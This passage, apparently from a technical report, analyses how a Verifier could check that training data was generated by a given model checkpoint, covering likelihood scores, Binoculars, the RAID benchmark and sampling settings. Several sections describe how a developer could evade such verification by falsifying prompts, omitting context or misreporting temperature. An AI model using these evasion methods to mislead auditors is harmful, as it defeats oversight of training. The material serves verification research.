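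The bell-curve approximation also needs enough uncertain tokens. In the chat replies measured in *From Simulation to Enaction*, the median entropy was near zero, so a 1,000-token reply might contain only a few dozen uncertain tokens. The approximation could then be inaccurate for extreme scores. A Verifier who holds the checkpoint can avoid this problem by generating many new answers to the same prompts and using the distribution of their scores instead.

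### A three-token example

Imagine a checkpoint that always chooses between the same three tokens, independently of what came before:

| Token | Checkpoint's probability | Surprisal (nats) | Outside source's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.2 |

The checkpoint's entropy is 0.802 nats per token, and the standard deviation of its surprisal is 0.703. For a sample of 400 tokens, the expected total surprisal is 320.7 nats, with a standard deviation of √400 × 0.703, or 14.1 nats. A sample generated by the checkpoint will usually have a total within about 28 nats of 320.7, which corresponds to a score between −2 and 2.

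The outside source uses the two rarer tokens more often, which raises the average surprisal to 1.122 nats per token. Its 400-token samples average 448.7 nats in total, 127.9 more than the expected total under the checkpoint's probabilities. Dividing this difference by 14.1 gives an average score of about +9.1.

Shorter samples are much harder to judge. If the Verifier accepts scores between −2.58 and 2.58 as on-policy, the normal distribution gives a miss rate of about 1 per cent at any reasonable length. The false-alarm rate for this outside source depends heavily on length:

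| Tokens in the sample | Average score of outside text | Approximate false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 29 per cent |
| 100 | 4.5 | 4 per cent |
| 400 | 9.1 | Less than one in a million |

The score can also miss a large difference. Suppose a source used A 77 per cent of the time, C 23 per cent of the time and never used B. Its average surprisal would be 0.802 nats, the same as the checkpoint's, so its average score would be zero and the Verifier would accept about 97 per cent of its samples as on-policy. Yet a 400-token sample from the checkpoint would contain about 80 Bs, with a negligible chance of containing none.

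AdaDetectGPT's learned function addresses this kind of blind spot. The Verifier can replace surprisal with any function of a token's probability chosen before looking at the sample, then subtract that function's expected value at each position. The argument for a mean of zero still holds. In the example, a function equal to 1 for token B and 0 for the others gives the source without Bs a score of −10. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a two-token language, where the average difference between surprisal and entropy vanishes as the model's two probabilities approach one half. Dividing by the standard deviation already solves the problem in that case, except at exactly one half, where the score is undefined. It does not remove the blind spot in languages with three or more tokens.

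### Why the published scores are not centred on zero

Bao and colleagues report that machine text typically scored around 3 and human text close to 0. With the sign reversed to match the standardised score, the machine figure is about −3, whereas it should have been 0 according to the derivation.

The most likely explanation is that the software left out improbable tokens when it generated the passages. Many programs sample only from the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling), or from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least p (top-p sampling). The tokens they keep have lower surprisal on average than the full distribution implies. In the three-token example, leaving out C gives 400-token samples an average score of −4.7.

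Bao and colleagues do not state the sampling settings for their main experiment. Mitchell and colleagues, whose choice of datasets they followed, describe sampling from the model's raw distribution. But raw samples scored by the model that generated them could not have an average score of 3. In separate tests in *Fast-DetectGPT*, the AUROC was 0.996 when sampling was limited to the top 30 tokens and 0.992 for the top 40. The main experiment's AUROC of 0.989 would fit a slightly looser limit.

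The score of human text also needs explaining, since one might expect a model to find other people's writing more surprising than its own. The reason lies in how models learn. Imagine raising all of a model's probabilities to a power β and rescaling them to add up to 1. Values of β above 1 make the model more confident, and values below 1 make it less so. At β = 1, the rate at which the average loss on a body of text changes with β is

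average surprisal − average entropy

If this difference were positive, the model could predict the text better by becoming less confident. Training can make this improvement by scaling the last layer's weights, so it pushes the two averages together on text like the training data. For a model that has only been pretrained, new human text similar to that data should therefore have an average score near zero, as Bao and colleagues found.

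This is a serious problem for the likelihood test, because the model's own samples at temperature 1 also average zero. Much of Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy may therefore depend on the missing improbable tokens. Results from Dubois and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested a version of the detector that used two related models, and they removed the prompts before scoring. The detector's AUROC was 0.87 when the generator sampled from the top 50 tokens, 0.76 when it sampled from the top 1,000, and below chance at temperature 1.1.

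A single document can still score far from zero even if the average over many documents is zero, because its author may be consistently more or less predictable than the model expects. Suppose that documents typically differ from the model's expectation by 0.1 nats per token in either direction, and that the standard deviation per token is 1.6 nats. About 75 per cent of external documents with 1,000 tokens would then score between −2.58 and 2.58, as would about 32 per cent of those with 10,000. These false-alarm rates would be far too high for a test of single samples.

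Detection may be easier when the model has already gone through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. With the same stand-in models, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT but 0.87 on the older GPT-3. Bao and colleagues suspect that later training skews a model towards high-probability tokens. Such a model might be too confident about text by other writers, which would give external data clearly positive scores. This would help the Verifier, since developers usually apply reinforcement learning to models that have had some fine-tuning, but it needs testing on real checkpoints.

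### The Verifier can set only one error rate in advance

A Verifier can choose the miss rate without any external text. The checkpoint and sampling settings fully determine the distribution of on-policy samples, so the Verifier can calculate or simulate how often a genuine sample will fall outside a given range. Zhou and colleagues set their threshold this way. In their analysis, the actual miss rate gets closer to the intended one as the text gets longer, provided the model's uncertainty is reasonably stable along the text.

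The false-alarm rate depends on who wrote the external data, which the Verifier does not know. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) points out that neither Fast-DetectGPT nor AdaDetectGPT controls the rate at which human text gets flagged. Zhou and colleagues give a bound on this rate, but it requires a collection of human passages from the same distribution as the texts under test. A Verifier who measures the false-alarm rate on known external text faces the same limitation, so the measured rate might be quite wrong for a dataset that the Prover bought from an unfamiliar supplier.

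Some cases would be hard even with complete knowledge of the external source. According to *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020), the best test's error falls exponentially with text length, at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sources (the average log-likelihood ratio per token), and this divergence shrinks as models get better at imitating human writing.

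Because of this asymmetry, the score is better at rejecting a claim that data is on-policy than at establishing one. A score of +9 is very strong evidence that the checkpoint did not write the sample under the declared settings. A score of 0.5 shows only that the sample is compatible with the checkpoint, and many external texts may be compatible too. This suits a Prover who has declared reinforcement learning and needs to show that the rollouts are genuine. A regulator looking for undeclared reinforcement learning needs to establish that data is on-policy, and nobody can calculate the error rate of that conclusion in advance. The guaranteed miss rate is of limited use to the regulator, because a Prover can push rollouts outside the accepted range by editing them or misreporting the temperature.

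The range should exclude very low scores as well as high ones. Fast-DetectGPT uses a one-sided threshold and flags any text that is sufficiently unsurprising, which is how its two stand-in models could detect text written by ChatGPT. A Verifier using the same rule would mistake many other models' output for the checkpoint's own. A two-sided range would at least exclude samples that are too predictable for the checkpoint to have written at temperature 1.

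### What a Verifier has that ordinary detectors lack

Ordinary detectors often have to estimate the model's probabilities, because companies that sell access to a model may reveal only those of the few most likely tokens, or none. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part of the distribution so that Fast-DetectGPT can run on such models. For models that return only text, Radvand and colleagues estimate the probabilities from repeated samples. In most settings, about 1,000 samples made their test nearly as accurate as it was with exact probabilities. A Verifier with the checkpoint can compute the entropy and variance exactly. If the transcript is complete, the Verifier also has the prompt, which detectors of essays and news articles usually lack.

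The number of samples may matter even more, because a training segment can contain thousands, whereas a teacher has one essay to judge. If all the samples are on-policy, the average of 1,000 scores should lie within about 0.06 of zero in 95 per cent of cases. The Verifier could therefore detect an average shift of 0.1, which would be too small to detect in a single sample. It would still have to allow for drift between checkpoints.

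The spread of the scores could reveal external data even when the average does not. The variance of 1,000 on-policy scores should be close to 1, normally between 0.9 and 1.1. The external documents in the earlier illustration, which are 1,000 tokens long and differ from the model's expectation by 0.1 nats per token, would give a variance of about 4.9. The Verifier would wrongly accept three-quarters of those documents if it tested them one at a time, but it could easily tell from the variance that they did not all come from the checkpoint.

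Pooling also allows a more detailed check, in which the Verifier groups a segment's tokens by the probability the checkpoint gave them and counts how often each group occurs. When the checkpoint gives a token a probability of 10 per cent, that token should occur about 10 per cent of the time. This check would catch the source that never used B, but external text would pass if the checkpoint's probabilities were accurate for it. A segment that mixes generated and external samples is harder to detect, because a modest share of external samples may change the average and the spread only slightly. The Verifier would then have to estimate that share, and would need some idea of how the external scores are distributed.

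## Binoculars: predictable text, missing prompts and false alarms

The standardised score compares a text's likelihood with the value expected under one model, and human writing can match that value on average. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by adding a second, closely related model. The resulting detector almost never flagged human text in the paper's main tests, but it raised many more false alarms in later tests on ordinary web pages.

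### The ratio and the second model

Binoculars uses two versions of Falcon, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The base version has only learned to continue text, while the instruct version has had further training in following instructions. The score is

B = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Log-perplexity is the average surprisal of the text's tokens under the instruct model. Log cross-perplexity is the expected surprisal, under the instruct model, of a next token drawn from the base model given the actual preceding text, averaged over all positions. B averages about 1 for human text, and Binoculars labels a text machine-generated if B is below a threshold, set at 0.901 for most of the tests. B is not a likelihood ratio, because the formula does not use the base model's probability for the actual token.

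Hans and colleagues reason that two related models resemble each other more than either resembles a human writer. Their results also fit a more specific explanation, which is that a base model imitates human writing, so its choices should be about as hard for the instruct model to predict as a human's. Human text should therefore score near 1, while text from an instruction-following model is easier to predict and scores lower. If the outside source in the earlier three-token example were the base model, the checkpoint's own text would have an average ratio of 0.80/1.12, or 0.71, and outside text would have a ratio of 1.

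If one model played both roles, the denominator would be that model's entropy, and both kinds of text could average a score of 1. Hans and colleagues found the one-model version competitive but less accurate. Accuracy also rose almost steadily as they gave the second model more instruction training.

A Verifier could build a similar pair from the current checkpoint and the base model the developer started from. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would probably help distinguish human text from the model's output, but text from other companies' instruction-following models might also score low.

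### False alarms in later tests

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, Binoculars caught 95 per cent of ChatGPT's news articles, 93 per cent of its stories and 98 per cent of its student essays. Log-perplexity alone caught 65, 86 and 78 per cent. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, however. The news collection contained 2,500 human articles, and 0.01 per cent of that is less than one article, so in practice the threshold flagged none of them. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12 per cent.

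Binoculars detected newer models unevenly. It caught about 90 per cent of GPT-4's answers in one large public collection, but only 42 per cent of 129 answers that Hans and colleagues generated with GPT-4 in March 2024. It caught 97 per cent of Gemini's answers.

Other researchers have since run the detector on text that predates capable language models, so every flag is a false alarm. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) used about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 1.3 million English web pages from before 2022, with a threshold that had flagged 1 per cent of a separate collection of human text.

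| Human text | Share that Binoculars flagged |
|---|---|
| *Washington Post* articles | 0.04 per cent |
| Web pages of at least 1,800 characters | 1.3 per cent |
| All English web pages | 3.0 per cent |
| Pages on .edu sites | 4.9 per cent |
| Web pages of 500 to 900 characters | 6.9 per cent |

With the same threshold, Binoculars detected 73 per cent of the machine text in a standard benchmark. In *Gen-Review* (2025) it detected every peer review that the researchers had generated with AI. It also flagged some reviews submitted to a conference, but nobody knows whether the reviewers had used AI.

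The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on the type and length of the text. A Verifier who expected 1 per cent false alarms and saw 6.9 per cent of a segment of short web pages flagged might wrongly conclude that about 6 per cent of the segment was on-policy. Comparison text needs to match the segment in length as well as type.

### The capybara problem

Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer's mentions of a capybara and black holes are predictable if you know the prompt. Falcon, which was not given the prompt, assigned the answer a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. A detector that used log-perplexity alone would have classified it as human-written. Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-generated, with a score of 0.73, because the odd subject also raised the cross-perplexity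 to about 3.0.

Dividing by the expected surprisal does not fully make up for a missing prompt. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, had a Llama 2 chat model summarise texts and tried to tell its summaries from 200 human-written news texts. They used small stand-in models to score the summaries with and without the original request, which included the full text to summarise.

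| Detector | AUROC without the prompt | AUROC with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of having the prompt. Taguchi and colleagues scored the human texts without any prompt in both conditions, so in the second condition only the machine texts were preceded by a helpful source document. A fair comparison would score both kinds of text with a matching prompt.

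The effect on the standardised score depends on what the prompt contributed. Suppose the checkpoint wrote a token in context c, but the Verifier scores it in a different context c′. The average difference between surprisal and entropy at that position is no longer zero. It becomes

D(p_c ‖ p_c′) + H(p_c) − H(p_c′)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions in the two contexts and H is the entropy in each.

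If an answer repeats a three-digit order number from the prompt, a checkpoint without the prompt might still predict a number but assign equal probability to all 1,000 possibilities. The surprisal and entropy would both be 6.9 nats, so the score would hardly change. "Capybara" would raise the score if the checkpoint gave "man" or "woman" a high probability at that point. The word might have a surprisal of 12 nats where the entropy is only 3, so five such words would add 45 nats to the total. In the earlier example of a 400-token sample with a standard deviation of 14 nats, this would raise the score by about 3, enough for the Verifier to reject a genuine rollout.

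### Incomplete or altered transcripts

A missing prompt therefore tends to make the test miss generated samples, which would help a Prover who wants to hide reinforcement learning. A developer might also leave out the prompt for innocent reasons, such as generating answers with a long instruction and then training on the answers alone, so that the model learns to follow the instruction without being given it. The Verifier needs the context used to generate the samples, which may differ from the context used in training.

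The same applies to system messages, the standing instructions that users of a chat product usually do not see. When Hans and colleagues told a Llama 2 model to write like a pirate, Binoculars missed only 1 percentage point more of its output. But Binoculars only has to detect that some language model wrote the text. A test for one particular checkpoint relies on that checkpoint's exact probabilities, and without the instruction the checkpoint would give pirate vocabulary very low probabilities.

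Tool output in an agent's session does not count towards the score, but the Verifier must still include it in the context. If an agent looks up a flight and then books it, the airline and departure time in the booking are predictable only from the search result. A transcript that leaves out the result, or replaces it with another, makes the agent's own words look external.

Context seems to matter more for models with chat training. *Glimpse* tested this by changing only the prompt placed before the text under test. With GPT-4 as the scoring model, accuracy ranged from 0.73 with an empty prompt to 0.97 with the best one. Two older base models were much less sensitive to the prompt.

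If the prompt is lost, a Verifier could try to reconstruct it. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) found that the average entropy of human and generated code overlapped heavily when the scoring model was given only the code, and separated better when the task description was added. Its method infers a likely task from the code, then scores the code with that task in front of it. This would recover a general request such as "sort this list", but probably not an order number or a search result.

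A Prover can also alter a prompt to make external text look on-policy. Suppose the Prover bought some rollouts from a supplier but has to show that the model being trained generated them. The Prover could declare that each prompt contained the full text and asked the model to repeat it. The checkpoint would then predict nearly every token with confidence, and the score would be close to zero. The likelihood test would not expose the false prompt, though retraining the segment might.

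### Memorised and routine text

Copied text can cause false alarms even when nobody is cheating. Hans and colleagues tried Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and it flagged the US Constitution (0.76), Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech (0.81) and a passage from *Cosmos* (0.85). They consider this acceptable for a detector of machine text, since a language model might well produce these passages. A Verifier cannot accept it, because the developer may simply have included the Constitution in the training data.

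For example, suppose a programmer pastes a 200-token software licence into a file, and the checkpoint has memorised the licence and gives each correct token a probability of 0.999. For simplicity, assume the remaining 0.001 always goes to a single alternative. The checkpoint would write the same 200 tokens with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, while someone copying the licence would write them with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.82, which is so close to 1 that the licence gives the Verifier almost no evidence about whether the checkpoint or a person produced the text.

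This passage has a standardised score of about −0.45, well inside any reasonable range for on-policy text. A one-model version of Binoculars would divide a surprisal of 0.0010 nats per token by an entropy of 0.0079 and get 0.13, which looks like overwhelming evidence of machine authorship. Ratios are unreliable when both numbers are close to zero. The standardised score is safer, but a Verifier who treats every score near zero as on-policy would still raise a false alarm.

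The Verifier would work better with a third verdict, "not enough evidence". It could count only the positions where the checkpoint's entropy exceeds some minimum, and return that verdict when a sample has too few of them. Choosing positions by entropy does not bias the score, because the entropy at each position is fixed before the model draws the token there. Choosing them by surprisal would, because surprisal depends on which token is drawn.

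Using Binoculars on code requires particular care, because Hans and colleagues did not test it on code and some programming languages are more predictable than others. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured perplexity across several languages and models, and found it consistently low for Java and high for Shell, a language for short system scripts. A Verifier would therefore probably need longer samples of Java than of Shell.

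Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a given text, so its results help show how common memorisation is. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest methods on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It worked better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Most training documents apparently have little detectable effect on the model, so strong memorisation should mainly affect text that appears many times in the data, although models larger than those tested may memorise more.

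Still, a score based on likelihood can fail to distinguish text that a model wrote from text that it has learned. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) showed that many methods for detecting machine-written text, and many for membership inference (detecting whether a text was in the training data), compare a text's likelihood under the model with its likelihood under the true distribution of text. Methods designed for one task often worked well on the other, and one text detector outperformed the best membership-inference methods at membership inference.

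This matters when a developer trains on the same examples several times, as is common in fine-tuning. By the second pass, the preceding checkpoint has learned the examples and will assign them higher probability. A Verifier with the full transcript can avoid the problem by scoring each example under the checkpoint from before its first appearance. This does not help with text that the model was trained on in an earlier stage that has no transcript.

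### The calibration limit

If a checkpoint predicted external text perfectly, its own samples would have the same distribution as that text. The false-alarm and miss rates of any test would then add up to 1, as they do for random guessing.

Tests are also weak when the match is merely close. Let k be the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between the checkpoint and the external source. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that for any test on n tokens

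false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(n × k / 2)

If k is 0.001 nats, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.78 for a 100-token sample. The bound reaches zero at 2,000 tokens, so longer samples or many samples combined might still reveal the difference.

The standardised score can fail long before a model reaches this limit, because training tends to bring a base model's average surprisal on human text close to its entropy. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence from human text in three tasks, using models trained on the same tasks. In all three, the differences between each token's surprisal and the model's entropy clustered around zero. The models were small by current standards, and one was a version of GPT-2.

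Base models are nevertheless far from perfect at imitating human text, especially over long passages. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that their entropy drifts as they generate text, whereas a perfectly calibrated model's would stay constant. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, comparing the entropy of each model's own output, up to 1,024 tokens long, with its average surprisal on human text. Entropy rose above that surprisal as the output grew longer.

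Larger models were not much better at prose. The gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 on stories and Wikipedia text, and −0.3 on code. Cao and colleagues calculate that even with an exponent of −0.1, shrinking the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

These results are compatible with those of Meister and colleagues, who measured surprisal and entropy at the same positions in human text. Human writing and a base model's long samples can both score near zero but differ in entropy, which gives the Verifier another signal. A long sample from a base model at temperature 1 should have higher entropy than human text on the same subject.

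Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, part of the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowered a model's output entropy and raised its surprisal on human text. The largest models ended up with too little entropy, although the pattern varied between model families. This supports the earlier suggestion that external text should get positive scores from a fine-tuned checkpoint.

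Studies of question answering also support the likelihood test, but only indirectly, because confidence in an answer is a different quantity from surprisal per token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models' confidence in their answers usually matched their accuracy, even in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Instruction tuning made the match worse, as did letting base models reason before answering mathematics questions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes base models' better calibration as a consistent finding, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards is known to worsen calibration.

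The advantage may not last through a long stage of fine-tuning on external examples. The examples may be improbable under a checkpoint from the start of the stage, but a checkpoint from the middle has adapted to their style and gives new examples scores near zero. An honest developer could then face more false alarms in later segments. The Verifier should therefore examine the first segments of each stage, where genuine rollouts would already score near zero but unfamiliar external data would not.

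### Machine-written text in web data

Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI had generated or edited the text on about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data, and corrected for the error rates of two detectors. The share was about 33 per cent for English-only pages and 17 per cent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 per cent on .com sites and about 6 per cent on .gov and .edu sites.

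Estimates for new material are higher. Visokay and colleagues cite a study that put the share at about 35 per cent of pages newly saved by the Internet Archive by mid-2025, and another by the company Graphite that found AI had written nearly half of new English-language articles. The overall share is lower because most archived pages still have older text, but it has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025.

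A Verifier who used Binoculars unchanged would raise many false alarms on such data. If 24,000 of 100,000 pages were machine-written, then at the detection rate of 73 per cent and the false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, Binoculars would flag about 17,400 machine-written pages and 2,300 human ones. All of these would be false alarms, because the checkpoint wrote none of them. The real number would probably be lower, because the 24 per cent includes pages that AI only edited, and in a separate test Binoculars caught 34 per cent of texts that people had written together with a model.

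A score that uses the checkpoint itself should do better, since most of these pages come from models that assign different probabilities to text. Pages written by closely related models would be harder to rule out. The checkpoint may also have learned from so much machine-written text that it predicts more such text accurately, which would bring more external samples close to the calibration limit.

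Checking dates is a simpler defence, because a checkpoint cannot have written a page that Common Crawl published before the training run began. The Prover could declare which archive each web document came from, and the Verifier could look up a random selection. An exact match in an archive that predates the run would show that the checkpoint did not write the document, whatever its score. Failing to find a match would not prove that it did, because developers also use private and licensed data.

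Machine-written pages also complicate the choice of comparison text. Pages from before 2022 were almost certainly written by humans, so Visokay and colleagues used them to measure false alarms. A threshold based only on those pages could be badly wrong for a dataset collected in 2026. The Verifier would also need recent pages, including some written by known models other than the checkpoint.

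## The RAID benchmark: how temperature and sampling settings change the score

The calculations so far mostly assume that text is sampled from a checkpoint's unaltered probabilities. Developers often alter those probabilities during sampling, so the same checkpoint can produce text with very different scores. RAID, a large public collection of human and machine-written texts for comparing detectors, shows how large the effect can be.

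### RAID and later comparisons

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) starts with 14,971 human-written texts of eight kinds: research paper abstracts, book plot summaries, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven models generated 509,014 texts with the same titles. The models included GPT-2, GPT-4, and the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and MPT 30B. Copies altered to fool detectors brought the collection to about 6.3 million texts.

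Each model generated texts with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and with random sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1. The open models also generated texts with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors, with thresholds set to flag 5 per cent of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars used their usual stand-in models, none of which had generated any of the texts. The table shows the percentage of the open models' texts that these two detectors flagged.

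| How the program chose tokens | Fast-DetectGPT, chat models | Fast-DetectGPT, base models | Binoculars, chat models | Binoculars, base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 98.6 | 97.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Random sampling | 96.2 | 79.7 | 99.7 | 72.4 |
| Greedy with penalty | 74.5 | 56.1 | 86.6 | 62.3 |
| Random sampling with penalty | 40.5 | 0.6 | 60.6 | 0.6 |

Switching from greedy decoding to random sampling made little difference for chat models, probably because they give most of the probability to one or two tokens, so both methods often pick the same one. It mattered much more for base models, whose random samples imitate human writing.

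The figures of 0.6 per cent are below the 5 per cent rate at which the detectors flagged human texts. A repetition penalty makes a model less likely to repeat words, including necessary ones such as "the", so the text becomes more surprising than human writing. Both detectors classify surprising text as human. The best of the 12 detectors on this material, a classifier trained on GPT-2's output, caught 53 per cent.

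Dubois and colleagues measured the effect in finer steps, using texts generated by the small model Llama-3.2-3B. The next table lists perplexity, which is the exponential of average surprisal. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3.

| Setting | Perplexity | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | Binoculars, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
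| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

An AUROC near zero means that almost all the machine texts scored as more human than the human ones. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, and Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to Binoculars for unusually high scores.

In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), raising the temperature also let 86 of 100 texts that a detector had caught pass as human. The trained detector in *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) kept its accuracy at temperatures missing from its training data, but it was tested only up to temperature 1.

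Current models are hard to detect with simple scores at any setting. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that, at temperature 0.7, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.94 on news by the small model OPT-2.7B and 0.67 on stories by GPT-5-chat.

### The formulas

Let p(v) be the checkpoint's probability for token v at some position. Sampling at temperature T replaces it with

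p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. According to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), lowering the temperature improves the quality of the text but makes it less varied.

Top-k and top-p sampling both keep a set K of tokens and rescale their probabilities:

p_K(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u) over u in K, if v is in K, and 0 otherwise

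For top-k sampling, K is the set of the k most probable tokens. For top-p sampling, K is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

A repetition penalty changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a penalty that divides the logit of each token already used by a factor θ if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by θ if it is negative. θ is typically between 1.1 and 1.3, and RAID used 1.2. Dugan and colleagues write the penalty as a division in all cases, which would make a token with a negative logit more probable. A Verifier therefore needs the Prover's sampling code as well as θ.

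Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that their text-generation software's defaults could exclude more tokens than the setting they had chosen. An honest Prover could misreport a run in the same way, by declaring the temperature but overlooking a default top-k limit.

### How temperature shifts the score

Write S(v) for the surprisal of token v under the unaltered checkpoint. Since p(v) = e^(−S(v)), the probability at temperature T is proportional to e^(−S(v)/T). Let β = 1/T and let Z be the sum of e^(−βS(v)) over all tokens. The average surprisal of a token drawn at temperature T is then

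E_T = −d(ln Z)/dβ

Differentiating again gives dE_T/dβ = −Var_T(S), where Var_T(S) is the variance of surprisal at that temperature. Converting from β back to T gives

dE_T/dT = Var_T(S) / T²

Lowering the temperature can only lower the expected surprisal, because expected surprisal changes with temperature at a rate proportional to a variance, which cannot be negative. The change is large where the model splits its probability between likely and unlikely tokens, and close to zero where it puts almost all its probability on one token. For temperatures near 1, the average standardised score of n tokens shifts by about √n × σ × (T − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of surprisal per token.

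This formula holds the earlier text fixed. When a model generates a whole text at a high temperature, an odd word it samples also makes the words after it harder to predict, which probably explains why perplexity rose so steeply in the tests by Dubois and colleagues.

In the earlier three-token example, the checkpoint's own samples average zero only at temperature 1:

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average surprisal (nats) | Average score, 400 tokens |
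|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.486 | −9.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.814 | 0.136 | 0.050 | 0.625 | −5.0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.802 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.645 | 0.227 | 0.128 | 0.889 | +2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.586 | 0.254 | 0.160 | 0.987 | +5.3 |

At temperature 0.5, nearly all samples score between −10.2 and −7.8. A Verifier who assumed temperature 1 and accepted scores between −2.58 and 2.58 would wrongly classify almost all of these rollouts as external.

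If the Prover declares the temperature truthfully, the Verifier can correct for it by computing surprisal, entropy and variance from p_T instead of p. The proof that on-policy samples average zero holds for whatever distribution the program sampled from, so the average returns to zero.

The test is then stronger than at temperature 1. In the example, text from the outside source averaged +9.1 against the checkpoint at temperature 1, but averages about +31 against the checkpoint at 0.5, because low-temperature text is more distinctive.

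A lower temperature also eases the calibration problem. Human text has an average score close to zero under a well-calibrated base model, while the model's own samples at temperature 0.9 have lower surprisal. If σ is 1.6 nats, as in the earlier illustration of human documents, the gap is roughly a quarter of a nat per token, whereas those documents typically differed from the model's expectation by only 0.1 nats. The gap would be smaller for a chat model that is nearly certain of most tokens.

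### Tokens that truncation rules out

With top-p sampling at 0.9, the three-token checkpoint never produces C, because the probabilities of A and B add up to 0.9. If it sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, the probability of seeing no C in 400 tokens would be 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁴². The absence of C would therefore reveal a false claim that the Prover had sampled without truncation.

A declared limit also gives the Verifier a simple check for external text, which is to look for tokens that the checkpoint could not have produced. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured how often human writers choose such tokens, using fiction, news and Wikipedia articles and five open models:

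| Setting | Share of human-chosen tokens ruled out |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18 per cent |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8 per cent |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 8 per cent |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 4 per cent |

A 400-token human text would contain about 32 tokens that top-p sampling at 0.9 could not have produced. If each token had an independent 8 per cent chance of falling outside the limit, the probability that the text contained none would be about e⁻³³. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that the exclusions may depend on one another, so the real probability could be much higher. Boilerplate might contain no such tokens, and text that another model generated with its own limit would probably contain fewer than human writing.

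The Verifier should also tolerate a few violations in genuine rollouts, because small numerical differences between the program that generated the text and the one that checks it can move a token across the limit.

Some developers already store the information needed for this check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with top-p sampling, which keeps the model from training on very unlikely tokens. The developers record which tokens the sampler could choose at each position and restrict the model to the same tokens during training. A Verifier could ask for these records and recompute some of them from the checkpoint.

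### Settings in published training recipes

Many reinforcement learning recipes use temperature 1 with no truncation, which suits the basic test. *DeepSearch* (2025) and *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both used these settings for training, but used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 to evaluate the finished model. A Verifier who took the settings from a published evaluation would therefore get the wrong distribution for the training samples.

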